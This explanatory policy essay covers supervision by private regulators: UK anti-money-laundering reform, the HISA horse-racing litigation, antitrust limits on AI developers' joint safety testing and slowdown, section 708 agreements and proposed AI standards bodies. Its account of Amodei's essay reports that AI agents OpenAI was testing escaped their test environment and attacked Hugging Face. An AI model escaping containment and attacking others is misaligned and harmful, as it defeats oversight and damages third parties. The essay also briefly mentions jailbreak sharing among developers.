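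Some respondents were concerned that a public supervisor would need to understand each profession. A solicitor's files contain privileged material, and Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own legal systems. The government accepted the point and said the FCA would build that expertise. A law firm will also have two regulators, the FCA for money laundering and its professional body for everything else. The government promised to limit duplicated forms and fees, but had not published an estimate of the costs when it announced the decision.

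The change requires an act of Parliament. In March 2026, OPBAS still described it as "subject to legislation", and the government had set no date for the handover. The professional bodies remain responsible for supervision until the law formally ends that role, and OPBAS continues to inspect them. Spotlight on Corruption expects the transition to last several years and wants major improvements in enforcement before it ends, but the bodies now have less reason to spend money on such improvements.

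## Horse racing and the government control that binding rules require

Britain is replacing its private supervisors because they were too soft on their members. A US federal appeals court ruled in June 2026 that American horse racing's private regulator has too much power to investigate and punish people, and that the FTC, which supervises the regulator, has too little control over it.

Each US state used to police its own horse races. In 2020 Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which provides for national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety in thoroughbred racing. The Act gives the job of writing and enforcing these rules to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware shortly before the Act passed.

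### HISA's powers over the sport

Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) described HISA's powers in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. People in the sport must agree to HISA's rules, which require them to cooperate with investigations, consent to searches and comply with subpoenas. HISA can fine them, suspend them and sue them in federal court to stop a violation. FINRA can neither issue subpoenas nor bring such suits. HISA has also barred Texas racetracks that did not register from broadcasting their races out of state.

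HISA contracts its doping enforcement to the Horseracing Integrity and Welfare Unit, run by the private company Drug Free Sport International. The unit tests horses without notice, investigates suspected violations and brings charges. By June 2026 HISA's website listed 3,307 rulings.

Liability is strict, so a person can be guilty without meaning to break a rule. Investigators found two buckets of a banned substance in one veterinarian's trailer two weeks after the ban took effect. HISA accepted that he had bought the substance long before the ban, had forgotten about it and had not tried to use it on a horse. He still got a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban from practice. An administrative law judge (an official who hears cases inside an agency) upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

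People who contest a charge go first to arbitration, then to an administrative law judge, then to the FTC if it agrees to hear the case, and finally to a federal court, according to *Off to the Races* (2026), the law firm FBT Gibbons' account of the litigation. The penalty applies during the appeal unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. A trainer banned for two years may therefore serve much of the ban before a government official decides whether it was justified.

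### The private nondelegation doctrine

The private nondelegation doctrine dates mainly from two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let the larger producers and the miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court objected that the rule-makers' interests might conflict with those of the firms that had to obey.

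Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards functioned "subordinately" to the commission. Courts have used the word ever since, though they disagree about how much control it requires.

In 2013 the D.C. Circuit considered a law that gave Amtrak, the passenger railroad, a role in writing standards affecting freight railroads. The court said that private parties could propose regulations if an agency "retains the discretion to approve, disapprove, or modify them". The Supreme Court set the decision aside in 2015, holding that Amtrak was part of the government. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, still uses the D.C. Circuit's test.

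*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The company projects the fund's costs, and the FCC uses the projections to set what carriers must pay. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can review its work from scratch, and the projections have no effect until the FCC adopts them.

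All these cases concern private bodies that write rules or supply figures. HISA also investigates and punishes people, and the older cases contain little about those powers.

### The litigation over HISA

Horse owners' and trainers' associations sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in November 2022. At the time, the FTC could check only whether a proposed HISA rule was consistent with the Act and with rules already in force. When people objected to HISA's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question HISA's judgment. The court held that this limited review made HISA, a private body, superior to the FTC.

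Congress amended the Act within weeks. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, wording taken from the provision that gives the SEC power over FINRA's rules. All three appeals courts that have considered the amendment agreed that it fixed the problem with rule-making.

The courts have not agreed about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld the whole scheme in 2023. It reasoned that the FTC could use its new power to control how HISA enforces the rules, for example by banning overbroad subpoenas or requiring free lawyers for people under suspicion. The Supreme Court at first declined to hear an appeal, as Horse Racing Nation's *Supreme Court will not hear challenge to ruling upholding HISA* reported.

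In July 2024 the Fifth Circuit disagreed with the Sixth Circuit and struck down HISA's enforcement powers. The Eighth Circuit sided with the Sixth later that year and refused to block enforcement, though one of its judges agreed with the Fifth. In October 2024 the Supreme Court stopped the Fifth Circuit's decision from taking effect while it considered whether to take the case.

On June 30, 2025, three days after *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court set aside all three appeals courts' judgments and told them to reconsider, without deciding whether HISA was constitutional. The Sixth Circuit upheld HISA again on December 17, 2025, relying on the FTC's power to review penalties afresh as well as its power over rules. The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement powers again on June 11, 2026.

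| Ruling | Does the FTC control HISA's rules? | Its investigations? | Its penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit, 2022 | No | Not decided | Not decided |
| Sixth Circuit, 2023 (set aside) | Yes, after the amendment | Yes, through rules | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit, 2024 (set aside) | Yes | No | No |
| Eighth Circuit, 2024 (set aside) | Yes | Yes, through rules | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit, 2025 | Yes | Yes, through rules | Yes, through fresh review |
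| Fifth Circuit, 2026 | Yes | No | No |

Duncan's main argument in 2026 was that the FTC can review a fine only after HISA has investigated, issued subpoenas, searched a barn, brought charges and judged them. A person who settles may never reach the FTC. He compared the scheme to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterward. Anyone in that city would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the law. The argument was easier to make about lawsuits, because the Act gives the FTC no role before or after HISA requests an injunction.

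He also rejected the idea that the FTC could solve the problem by requiring HISA to get permission before it searches or sues. The Act assigns those powers to HISA, and an agency can't use a regulation to change how a statute divides powers. This seems to me the better reading of the text for lawsuits and subpoenas, but it is in tension with the earlier part of the same opinion, which relied on regulations the FTC could write to answer a complaint that HISA's rules take effect too soon.

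The decision has changed little in horse racing so far. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold. Daily Racing Form quoted HISA as calling the result "expected". HISA continues to enforce its rules in most racing states, but not in Louisiana or West Virginia, where litigation has stopped it. Oklahoma and other states had already asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. The federal government and HISA had until August 28 to respond, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The Eighth Circuit had not issued its new decision by July.

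HISA has also lost a case over its racetrack fees, which depended partly on the size of each track's purses. Churchill Downs, the owner of the Kentucky Derby, challenged a bill of roughly $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal trial court in Kentucky found the fee formula "arbitrary and capricious". HISA now charges by the number of horses that start.

### What the FTC can see

An agency can't review a penalty afresh if it has only the penalty notice. It needs the laboratory results, the witness statements and the arbitrator's reasons. The same is true of a rule, since the FTC can hardly substitute its own policy on horseshoes without the evidence on which HISA based its own. The Act and the FTC's regulations give the FTC several kinds of record:

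- Under section 3053 of the Act, HISA must submit every proposed rule. The FTC publishes it for comment and has 60 days to decide. The FTC's procedural regulations also require HISA to explain the proposal and supply supporting documents.
- Section 3054(g) lets the FTC review the guidance that HISA issues about its rules.
- Section 3058 requires HISA to notify the FTC of final penalties. If the FTC or the person punished asks for a review, an administrative law judge considers the case afresh, and the FTC can then review the judge's decision. HISA has to produce its evidence to defend the penalty.
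- The FTC adopted a regulation in 2023 under which HISA submits its proposed budget each year for approval. The Act itself does not provide for this, and Duncan counted the lack of budget approval among the differences between HISA and the FCC's private company.
- A further FTC regulation, from 2024, requires HISA to file regular reports on its finances and performance.

These records cover finished work much more fully than work in progress. The FTC doesn't routinely get the file on a trainer whom HISA is still investigating or has decided not to charge. Duncan found nothing in the Act equivalent to the SEC's power to investigate and discipline FINRA. The Act also has no clause like the one that lets SEC staff examine "all records" at any time.

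The FTC could probably narrow this gap by requiring HISA to report its open and closed investigations. That rule would leave HISA in charge of investigating, so it might be lawful even under Duncan's strict reading of the Act. It wouldn't meet his constitutional objection, because the FTC could read about a bad search but couldn't stop it.

The courts' disagreement therefore affects when the FTC needs the files. On the Sixth Circuit's view, the FTC can wait for an appeal and then ask for the record. The Fifth Circuit's view requires the FTC to be able to intervene while HISA is still investigating, so it would need continuous information about cases that may be dropped. The FTC, as well as HISA, would then have a file on a trainer who turns out to be innocent.

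Some racing businesses want the FTC to examine HISA more closely. *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator* (Tupikova, 2026) reports on a four-page letter in which Churchill Downs asked for a review of HISA's governance, transparency and technology controls. The company is in a dispute with HISA over fees, but a business that deals with a regulator every week may know which records are worth inspecting.

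### Expulsion before review

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered a narrower question about timing. FINRA had ordered Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, to stop certain practices, then began an expedited proceeding to expel it for allegedly disobeying the order. The expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine argued that this gave a private body the power to close a business without a government decision.

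The court agreed that Alpine would probably win on that point. An expelled broker must stop trading at once, and its customers and staff may be gone by the time it wins at the SEC. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed, but let FINRA continue the proceeding. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding too, because he thought FINRA was exercising executive power without enough control by the president.

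*Alpine* requires much less of an agency than the Fifth Circuit's ruling on HISA. The SEC must review the case before the most drastic penalty takes effect, but FINRA can still demand documents, hold hearings and impose lesser penalties as before. *Alpine* was also a preliminary ruling about one firm, whereas the Fifth Circuit declared HISA's enforcement powers invalid in every application.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could still create a legal problem for HISA. Few trainers could keep their clients through a four-year suspension, even though it is not formally an expulsion. If a court treated the two alike, the FTC would have to review long suspensions before they began. That would be a manageable reform, and Congress could make it without giving the FTC control over every search.

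FINRA is in a stronger position than HISA on the wider question of government control. The SEC can investigate and sue brokers itself, revoke FINRA's registration and remove its directors. The FTC has no equivalent powers in horse racing, and only HISA's own board can remove its directors. Duncan relied on these differences but expressed no opinion on whether the SEC's control over FINRA is sufficient.

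### The president's control over the FTC

Eighteen days after the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the Supreme Court changed the FTC's own position. In March 2025 President Trump had dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter because her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court had upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), which also concerned an FTC commissioner.

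In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that under the ruling, Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The reasoning presumably applies to the NRC and FERC too. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Congress created many agencies assuming they would have some independence from the White House.

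The decision strengthens one link between HISA and the voters, because the president can now replace commissioners who supervise HISA badly. But the commissioners still can't replace HISA's directors or stop one of its lawsuits, so the weakness that the Fifth Circuit identified remains. The National HBPA, which brought the case, argues in its statement *5th Circuit Court of Appeals Strikes Down HISA for Third Time* that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president and that Congress has handed some of it to a private corporation.

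After *Slaughter*, a firm that gives records to a private regulator must also consider that the supervising agency's leaders can be fired for ignoring the president's wishes. An administration could use the agency's access to find material on a company it disliked, or to look for abuses that the agency had tolerated. Rules on who may read a record and for what purpose matter more because the officials enforcing them have no job security.

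### Liberty and the point of a private body

One argument for close supervision is that HISA can search barns, which is no less intrusive than a government search, yet trainers can't vote out its board. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* goes further and argues that HISA's directors are effectively federal officers, so the president, a court or a department head should appoint them. It warns that the government could otherwise avoid constitutional limits by giving its powers to corporations.

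The Fifth Circuit rejected Cato's position because the government neither created HISA nor chooses its directors. The court replied that the nondelegation doctrine already prevents the abuse Cato fears. That is true only if courts enforce the doctrine, which helps explain why the Fifth Circuit applies it so strictly.

The opposing argument is practical. Congress used a private body because the FTC's expertise is in advertising and mergers, not horses, and because the industry pays HISA's costs. If FTC lawyers had to approve each surprise drug test, the tests would be slower and perhaps easier to anticipate. The FTC would also need its own veterinarians and investigators, and taxpayers might then reasonably question the need for HISA. The FTC (2024) told the Supreme Court that the Fifth Circuit's decision was incorrect.

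That objection is strong against a duty to approve everything in advance, but the doctrine may not require one. The test that the Fifth Circuit quotes is whether the agency *retains the discretion* to approve, reject or modify what the private body does. An agency can have the power to halt a search and seldom use it. Congress could give the FTC the SEC's powers to investigate, sue and remove directors, and a right to examine HISA's records, while leaving daily testing to HISA. It would need to consider similar powers if it made the rules of an AI standards body binding.

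A right to intervene would accomplish little, however, if nobody at the FTC followed HISA's cases closely enough to know when to use it. Hammond found that agencies with strong legal powers over private regulators often deferred to them anyway. To avoid doing the same, the FTC would need at least a few people who could read a horse's laboratory report and tell whether HISA had charged the right person.

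## Joint testing among AI developers and the antitrust price of cooperation

The companies that build advanced AI models have no equivalent of HISA. They cooperate on safety through voluntary arrangements, and no US agency has a standing right to examine the records. Antitrust law could give the government access, because competitors who cooperate risk lawsuits and can get immunity under an existing statute if they let the government attend their meetings and copy their files.

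### What the developers share

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Six large companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

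- weaknesses in a model, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around its safeguards
- threats from people who try to break into a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons or attacking computer systems.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including designing tests, repairing vulnerabilities and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a rival's dangerous new capability can therefore build a test for it, but can't use the information to plan a competing product.

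The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the agreement's first year. The Forum also used the agreement to develop test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. It says the exchanges led to concrete improvements, but it doesn't count them or give an example of a specific repair. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how members enforce it.

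### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

In a joint evaluation, competing developers test one another's models or share test methods and results. OpenAI and Anthropic carried out the best-known one in early summer 2025. Anthropic ran its in-house safety tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI ran its own tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could already use all six models. Each company gave the other access through its API and relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

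OpenAI and Anthropic published separate reports on August 27, 2025. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse than its own models did.

Each company ran its own tests on the other's models, so each presumably kept the full transcripts. The public got the reports and selected examples. Neither company announced that it had given a complete set of records to a third party or a government.

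The exercise carried fairly little antitrust risk. The models were already on sale, and neither company had to tell the other when it would release its next one. Developers would probably learn more about safety from a test of an unreleased model, but the test would also reveal a company's plans to a competitor.

### What governments can see

An agency that wants the Frontier Model Forum's files has to ask for them or use compulsory process, as with any voluntary association. The Forum says it is still exploring how to share information with governments. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can request documents from a developer, but it does so to check that developer's own compliance.

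Britain's access is no more secure, since its AI Security Institute tests new models before release with developers' permission. The Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute early access, then changed its mind in October 2026, according to a Reuters report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Reuters also reports that a new US task force has told developers they must report security incidents. The government learns about one event from an incident report, but doesn't get access to the records of what developers have told one another.

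The Forum wants to keep sharing among members separate from reporting to regulators. It argues that companies would "rationally limit what they share" if sharing a problem triggered a duty to report it. NERC and INPO made the same argument about their own members, and the Forum hasn't measured the effect either. AI developers already have a commercial reason to withhold information, so it would be hard to tell how much they withheld for fear of regulators.

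### Why cooperation can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without studying their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. The Justice Department, the FTC and the states can bring antitrust cases, and private plaintiffs who win under the Sherman Act receive three times their damages.

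Sharing a jailbreak is unlikely to cause antitrust trouble, since it doesn't affect what either company sells or when. An agreement on release timing is riskier. Suppose one developer will be ready to release a model in March and its rival in June. If they agree to release nothing until both have passed a joint test in June, the first company's customers wait three months and the second company avoids three months of competition. Even if both are sincerely worried about safety, the agreement reduces output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* predicts that opponents will characterize such deals that way.

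Setting a common safety standard can have a similar effect. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues that a company that helps set the threshold for a class of models gains influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. For example, a large developer could support a test that it has already passed but that a smaller one would need a year to prepare for.

Good motives may not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court could reject a safety defense of an agreement to slow AI development for the same reason. Joint testing is at less risk because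 it can improve a product without stopping anyone from selling it.

Companies also lack up-to-date official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central, asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the agencies were still revising the guidelines. One think tank proposed protecting research collaborations whose members have less than 25 percent of the market. That would not protect a collaboration among the leading developers if their combined share is close to what their critics say.

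### The dispute over coordinated slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted developers to slow down until safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight, he published it then because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and because, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

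Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Because the second step posed a legal problem, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though it didn't have to join the companies' discussions (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). He considered regulating every US frontier developer more effective than voluntary coordination because regulation would cover companies that didn't want to cooperate (The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*).

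OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the pace but said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favorably that day. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

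Enforcers were unenthusiastic about an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq also reported the views of two former enforcers. Jonathan Kanter, Woodward's predecessor in the Biden administration, said genuine collaboration on safety and security needed no exemption because antitrust law didn't prohibit it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already dealt with dangerous products.

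David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought they should and to "stop pretending" they needed permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his argument that the two companies have a duopoly at the frontier and face heavy liability if their products cause damage, so each already has a business reason to be careful. But he also said the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it". Such an agreement between the two leading competitors would be close to what antitrust law forbids.

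Subscribers to the companies' products sued on September 18, six days after the essay appeared. Their proposed class action in a California federal court accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is the public exchange of September 12. They also cite a July statement by senior staff at several developers that competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026).

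That staff statement is also the best answer to Sacks. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, leaving the public little safer. The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that companies could ask the government to impose the same limits on everyone. A few public posts may also fall short of an agreement, since executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything.

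The critics don't object to all cooperation. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may jointly ask Congress or an agency for rules or an exemption. Kanter would allow real safety and security work. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but support safety talks with the right structure. The analysis on Mondaq gives more specific conditions for such talks: the project is narrowly defined, commercially sensitive information is kept out of it, each company stays free to make its own decisions, and the companies check whether the arrangement excludes competitors. A discussion of jailbreaks could meet all four conditions, but an agreement on release dates would deliberately restrict each company's freedom to make its own decisions.

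Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another favored an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, fearing a slippery slope otherwise.

### Section 708 and the pandemic agreement

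Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already grants antitrust immunity in exchange for access to records. It lets the president organize a "voluntary agreement" among competitors to help provide for the national defense. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* notes that the antitrust protections for certain voluntary agreements are permanent.

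The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 in 2020 to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate their response to the pandemic. Hospitals were short of masks and gowns, and companies that normally competed for orders needed to discuss who could supply what and where it should go. A meeting of competitors to divide up customers could normally lead to an antitrust prosecution.

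The U.S. Code requires the president to find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs. The president can delegate the work to Senate-confirmed officials. In March 2020 an executive order delegated the president's powers under this part of the Act, for the pandemic, to the secretary of health and the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes FEMA. An official with delegated powers must normally consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before approaching the industry, and must get the Attorney General's approval.

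A government official must chair the meetings where the companies draft the agreement, and the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman attend or send delegates. The official must announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Members of the public may attend unless the subject falls within an exception to the open-meetings law, and they can submit written views either way. The official sends a verbatim transcript to the Attorney General and the FTC. FEMA held an online public meeting on its draft agreement on May 21, 2020.

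The agreement then needs two approvals. The official in charge certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must find that its purpose couldn't reasonably be achieved with less harm to competition, or with no agreement at all. FEMA's agreement took effect on August 17, 2020, for five years. Participants carry out such an agreement through "plans of action", which set out what they will do. FEMA's first plan covered protective equipment such as masks.

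The participants must keep documents, minutes, transcripts and other data about how they carry out the agreement. They must agree in writing to let the official in charge, the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman inspect and copy these records at reasonable times and on reasonable notice. A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out the agreement. The two antitrust agencies can also attend, so they don't have to rely on minutes that someone may have edited, as happened in FINRA's Kansas City office.

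This access is narrower than the SEC's access to FINRA because it covers only records related to the agreement, so a mask manufacturer didn't have to open the rest of its files. But section 708 gives the public more access. Once the government has obtained a participant's records, the public can request them, and the agencies can withhold them only if they are classified, protected by another statute, or contain trade secrets or confidential business information. Section 708 doesn't include the broad exemption for examination reports that lets the SEC keep its FINRA inspections secret. A federal court in Washington can read disputed records in private and order their release. Even after *Argus Leader*, though, much of what a company hands over would probably still count as confidential business information.

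In return, participants get a defense to federal and state antitrust suits, civil and criminal. A company must prove that it followed section 708 and the agreement, that the plan covered its actions, and that the government actively supervised the work. It loses the defense if it acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law. The Attorney General or the official in charge can end the agreement at any time, and the companies have no immunity for anything they do afterward.

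### An illustration with an AI model

No developer is known to have used section 708 for a joint evaluation, so the following example is hypothetical. Four developers want to test an unreleased model, built by one of them, for its ability to attack the electric grid. They also want to agree that none of them will release a model with that ability until adequate safeguards are in place.

1. **Finding.** The president finds that AI-assisted attacks on the grid may pose a direct threat to the national defense and puts the commerce secretary in charge. This might invite a legal challenge. The FTC describes section 708 as a way to solve "production and distribution problems", which fits masks better than safety tests, though the statute's own wording is broader.
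2. **Drafting.** The secretary consults the antitrust agencies, gets the Attorney General's approval and issues procedural rules, then calls the developers to a public meeting. She can close the part about methods of attack. The participants must reasonably represent the industry or a segment of it, so the four can't simply leave out an inconvenient rival.
3. **Approval.** The Attorney General has to decide whether the developers could achieve the same thing without immunity. For the testing he might well say yes, since officials have said that existing law allows safety work. The agreement on release is more likely to need protection, and it is also the part that does most harm to competition.
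4. **Testing.** The developers keep the prompts, the model's answers, the scores and the minutes. A federal employee sits in on their meetings. The FTC's staff can copy the results and see whether one developer objected to the test because it was badly designed or because its own model had failed.
5. **Delay.** The model fails, and its developer postpones the release by three weeks. The defense covers the delay only if the plan of action includes release decisions. If two executives use a coffee break to agree on subscription prices, they have no defense at all.
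6. **Ending.** A new administration loses interest and terminates the agreement. The developers may each keep holding back their models, but they can no longer promise one another to do so.

The main practical objection is that these agreements are slow to set up. FEMA's took effect nearly five months after the executive order, during an emergency and even though the need for masks was clear. A frontier developer may release more than one model in that time. The government could reduce the delay by approving a general agreement in advance and adding a short plan of action for each new model, though the agencies would still have to supervise every test.

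As in horse racing, the government also needs people who can understand the records. An antitrust lawyer reading about a dispute over how to score a cyberattack test may not notice that one side has chosen the scoring method to keep a competitor off the market.

### Comfort without access

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. They can take several routes, which differ in protection and oversight. Routes that are easier to use than section 708 give the government far fewer records to inspect.

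| Route | What companies get | What the government sees |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | A description of conduct the agencies are unlikely to challenge | Nothing extra |
| Business-review letter | The Justice Department's current intention not to sue over a specific plan | What the companies submit with their request |
| Research-venture notification | Review under the rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | The members' names and the venture's purpose |
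| Section 708 agreement | A defense to federal and state antitrust suits | Meetings, transcripts and records of the joint work |

The model for a policy statement is the one the Justice Department and the FTC issued on cybersecurity in April 2014. They said companies could share technical information about threats, such as malware signatures, without much antitrust risk if they designed the exchange properly. The statement didn't cover exchanges about prices, output or business plans. The Forum's agreement looks much like the technical exchanges it did cover. Mondaq adds that the same reasoning wouldn't necessarily apply to coordination on the pace of development or release dates.

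A business-review letter gives more specific assurance. A company describes a plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, though it can change its position later. In April 2020, months before FEMA's agreement took effect, the department sent such a letter to five medical distributors, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, that were working with the government on supplies. It had promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days. The department can question the companies before it replies, but the letter gives it no continuing right to attend their meetings or inspect their records.

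Neither a statement nor a letter stops a private lawsuit. A judge may find the agencies' view persuasive, but the subscribers who sued in September could still pursue their case. Developers that want to coordinate releases therefore have a reason to prefer immunity, even if every current enforcer is friendly.

The enforcers' reassurances may have weakened the government's bargaining position on joint testing. A developer that can share test results without an exemption has little reason to accept a federal employee at its meetings and open its minutes to the FTC. The agencies could still attach conditions to their guidance, for example by limiting favorable letters to collaborations that keep full records for five years and produce them on request. That would give the agencies some of the access section 708 provides without its long approval process. A company that disliked the terms could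 go ahead without a letter.

### Guidance by December 2026

In September the Justice Department was considering new antitrust guidance on AI safety, but it doesn't appear to have issued any by early December. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), the guidance it published on December 3 instead covers how prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of businesses that build or use AI, with emphasis on continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on automated authority.

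The guidance came from the department's Super Intelligence Task Force, formed on November 5. Woodward is one of its two leaders. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence of any kind.) A developer may therefore have to show Woodward's prosecutors that it tests its systems independently, while waiting for his antitrust lawyers to say how far it can involve a competitor in the tests.

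## Proposals for an AI standards body and what they say about government access

A developer can take part in joint testing and then ignore the results. In 2026 several people proposed a stronger arrangement, in which a private body would write safety rules for every frontier developer and check that the developers followed them. Most of the proposals put a federal agency in charge of the body. The version that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning has no government oversight, so officials would have no special right to read the body's files.

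### The April proposal

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed a supervised SRO for frontier AI (*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). He argued that a developer can lose customers and investors if it spends longer on safety than its rivals do, and that a rule binding every developer removes this disadvantage. He doubted that a government agency could write such rules alone, because much of the necessary information is proprietary or known only to the developers' staff, and the rules would need substantial changes with each generation of models.

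Under his plan, Congress would create a new agency and require AI companies above a certain size to join the SRO. The threshold might depend on computing power, revenue or research spending. The agency would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the SRO. Each member would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would have the final say over rules and penalties. Small changes, such as an update to a test, could take effect immediately, as minor FINRA rules do, though the agency could suspend them afterward.

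In Thomas's example, a model scores above a threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk. Its developer must then submit the results of further safety tests before releasing it. If the developer releases it without doing so, the Forum can suspend the model and impose a fine. If the Forum does nothing, an agency with its own enforcement powers could sue to suspend the model.

The agency could sue only if it knew about the test score. The April article gives the agency no right to examine the Forum's files and doesn't require the Forum to keep any. Thomas does recommend strong protections for whistleblowers. He also points out that an agency could watch perhaps a dozen developers much more closely than financial regulators can watch more than 3,000 brokers, but by watching the developers it might still not learn why the Forum had decided against punishing one.

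### Plans from Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

In June, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for federal regulation of AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google adopted the FINRA structure and called its version a "FARO". Google's rules would also cover foreign models. In the long run, Google wanted each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

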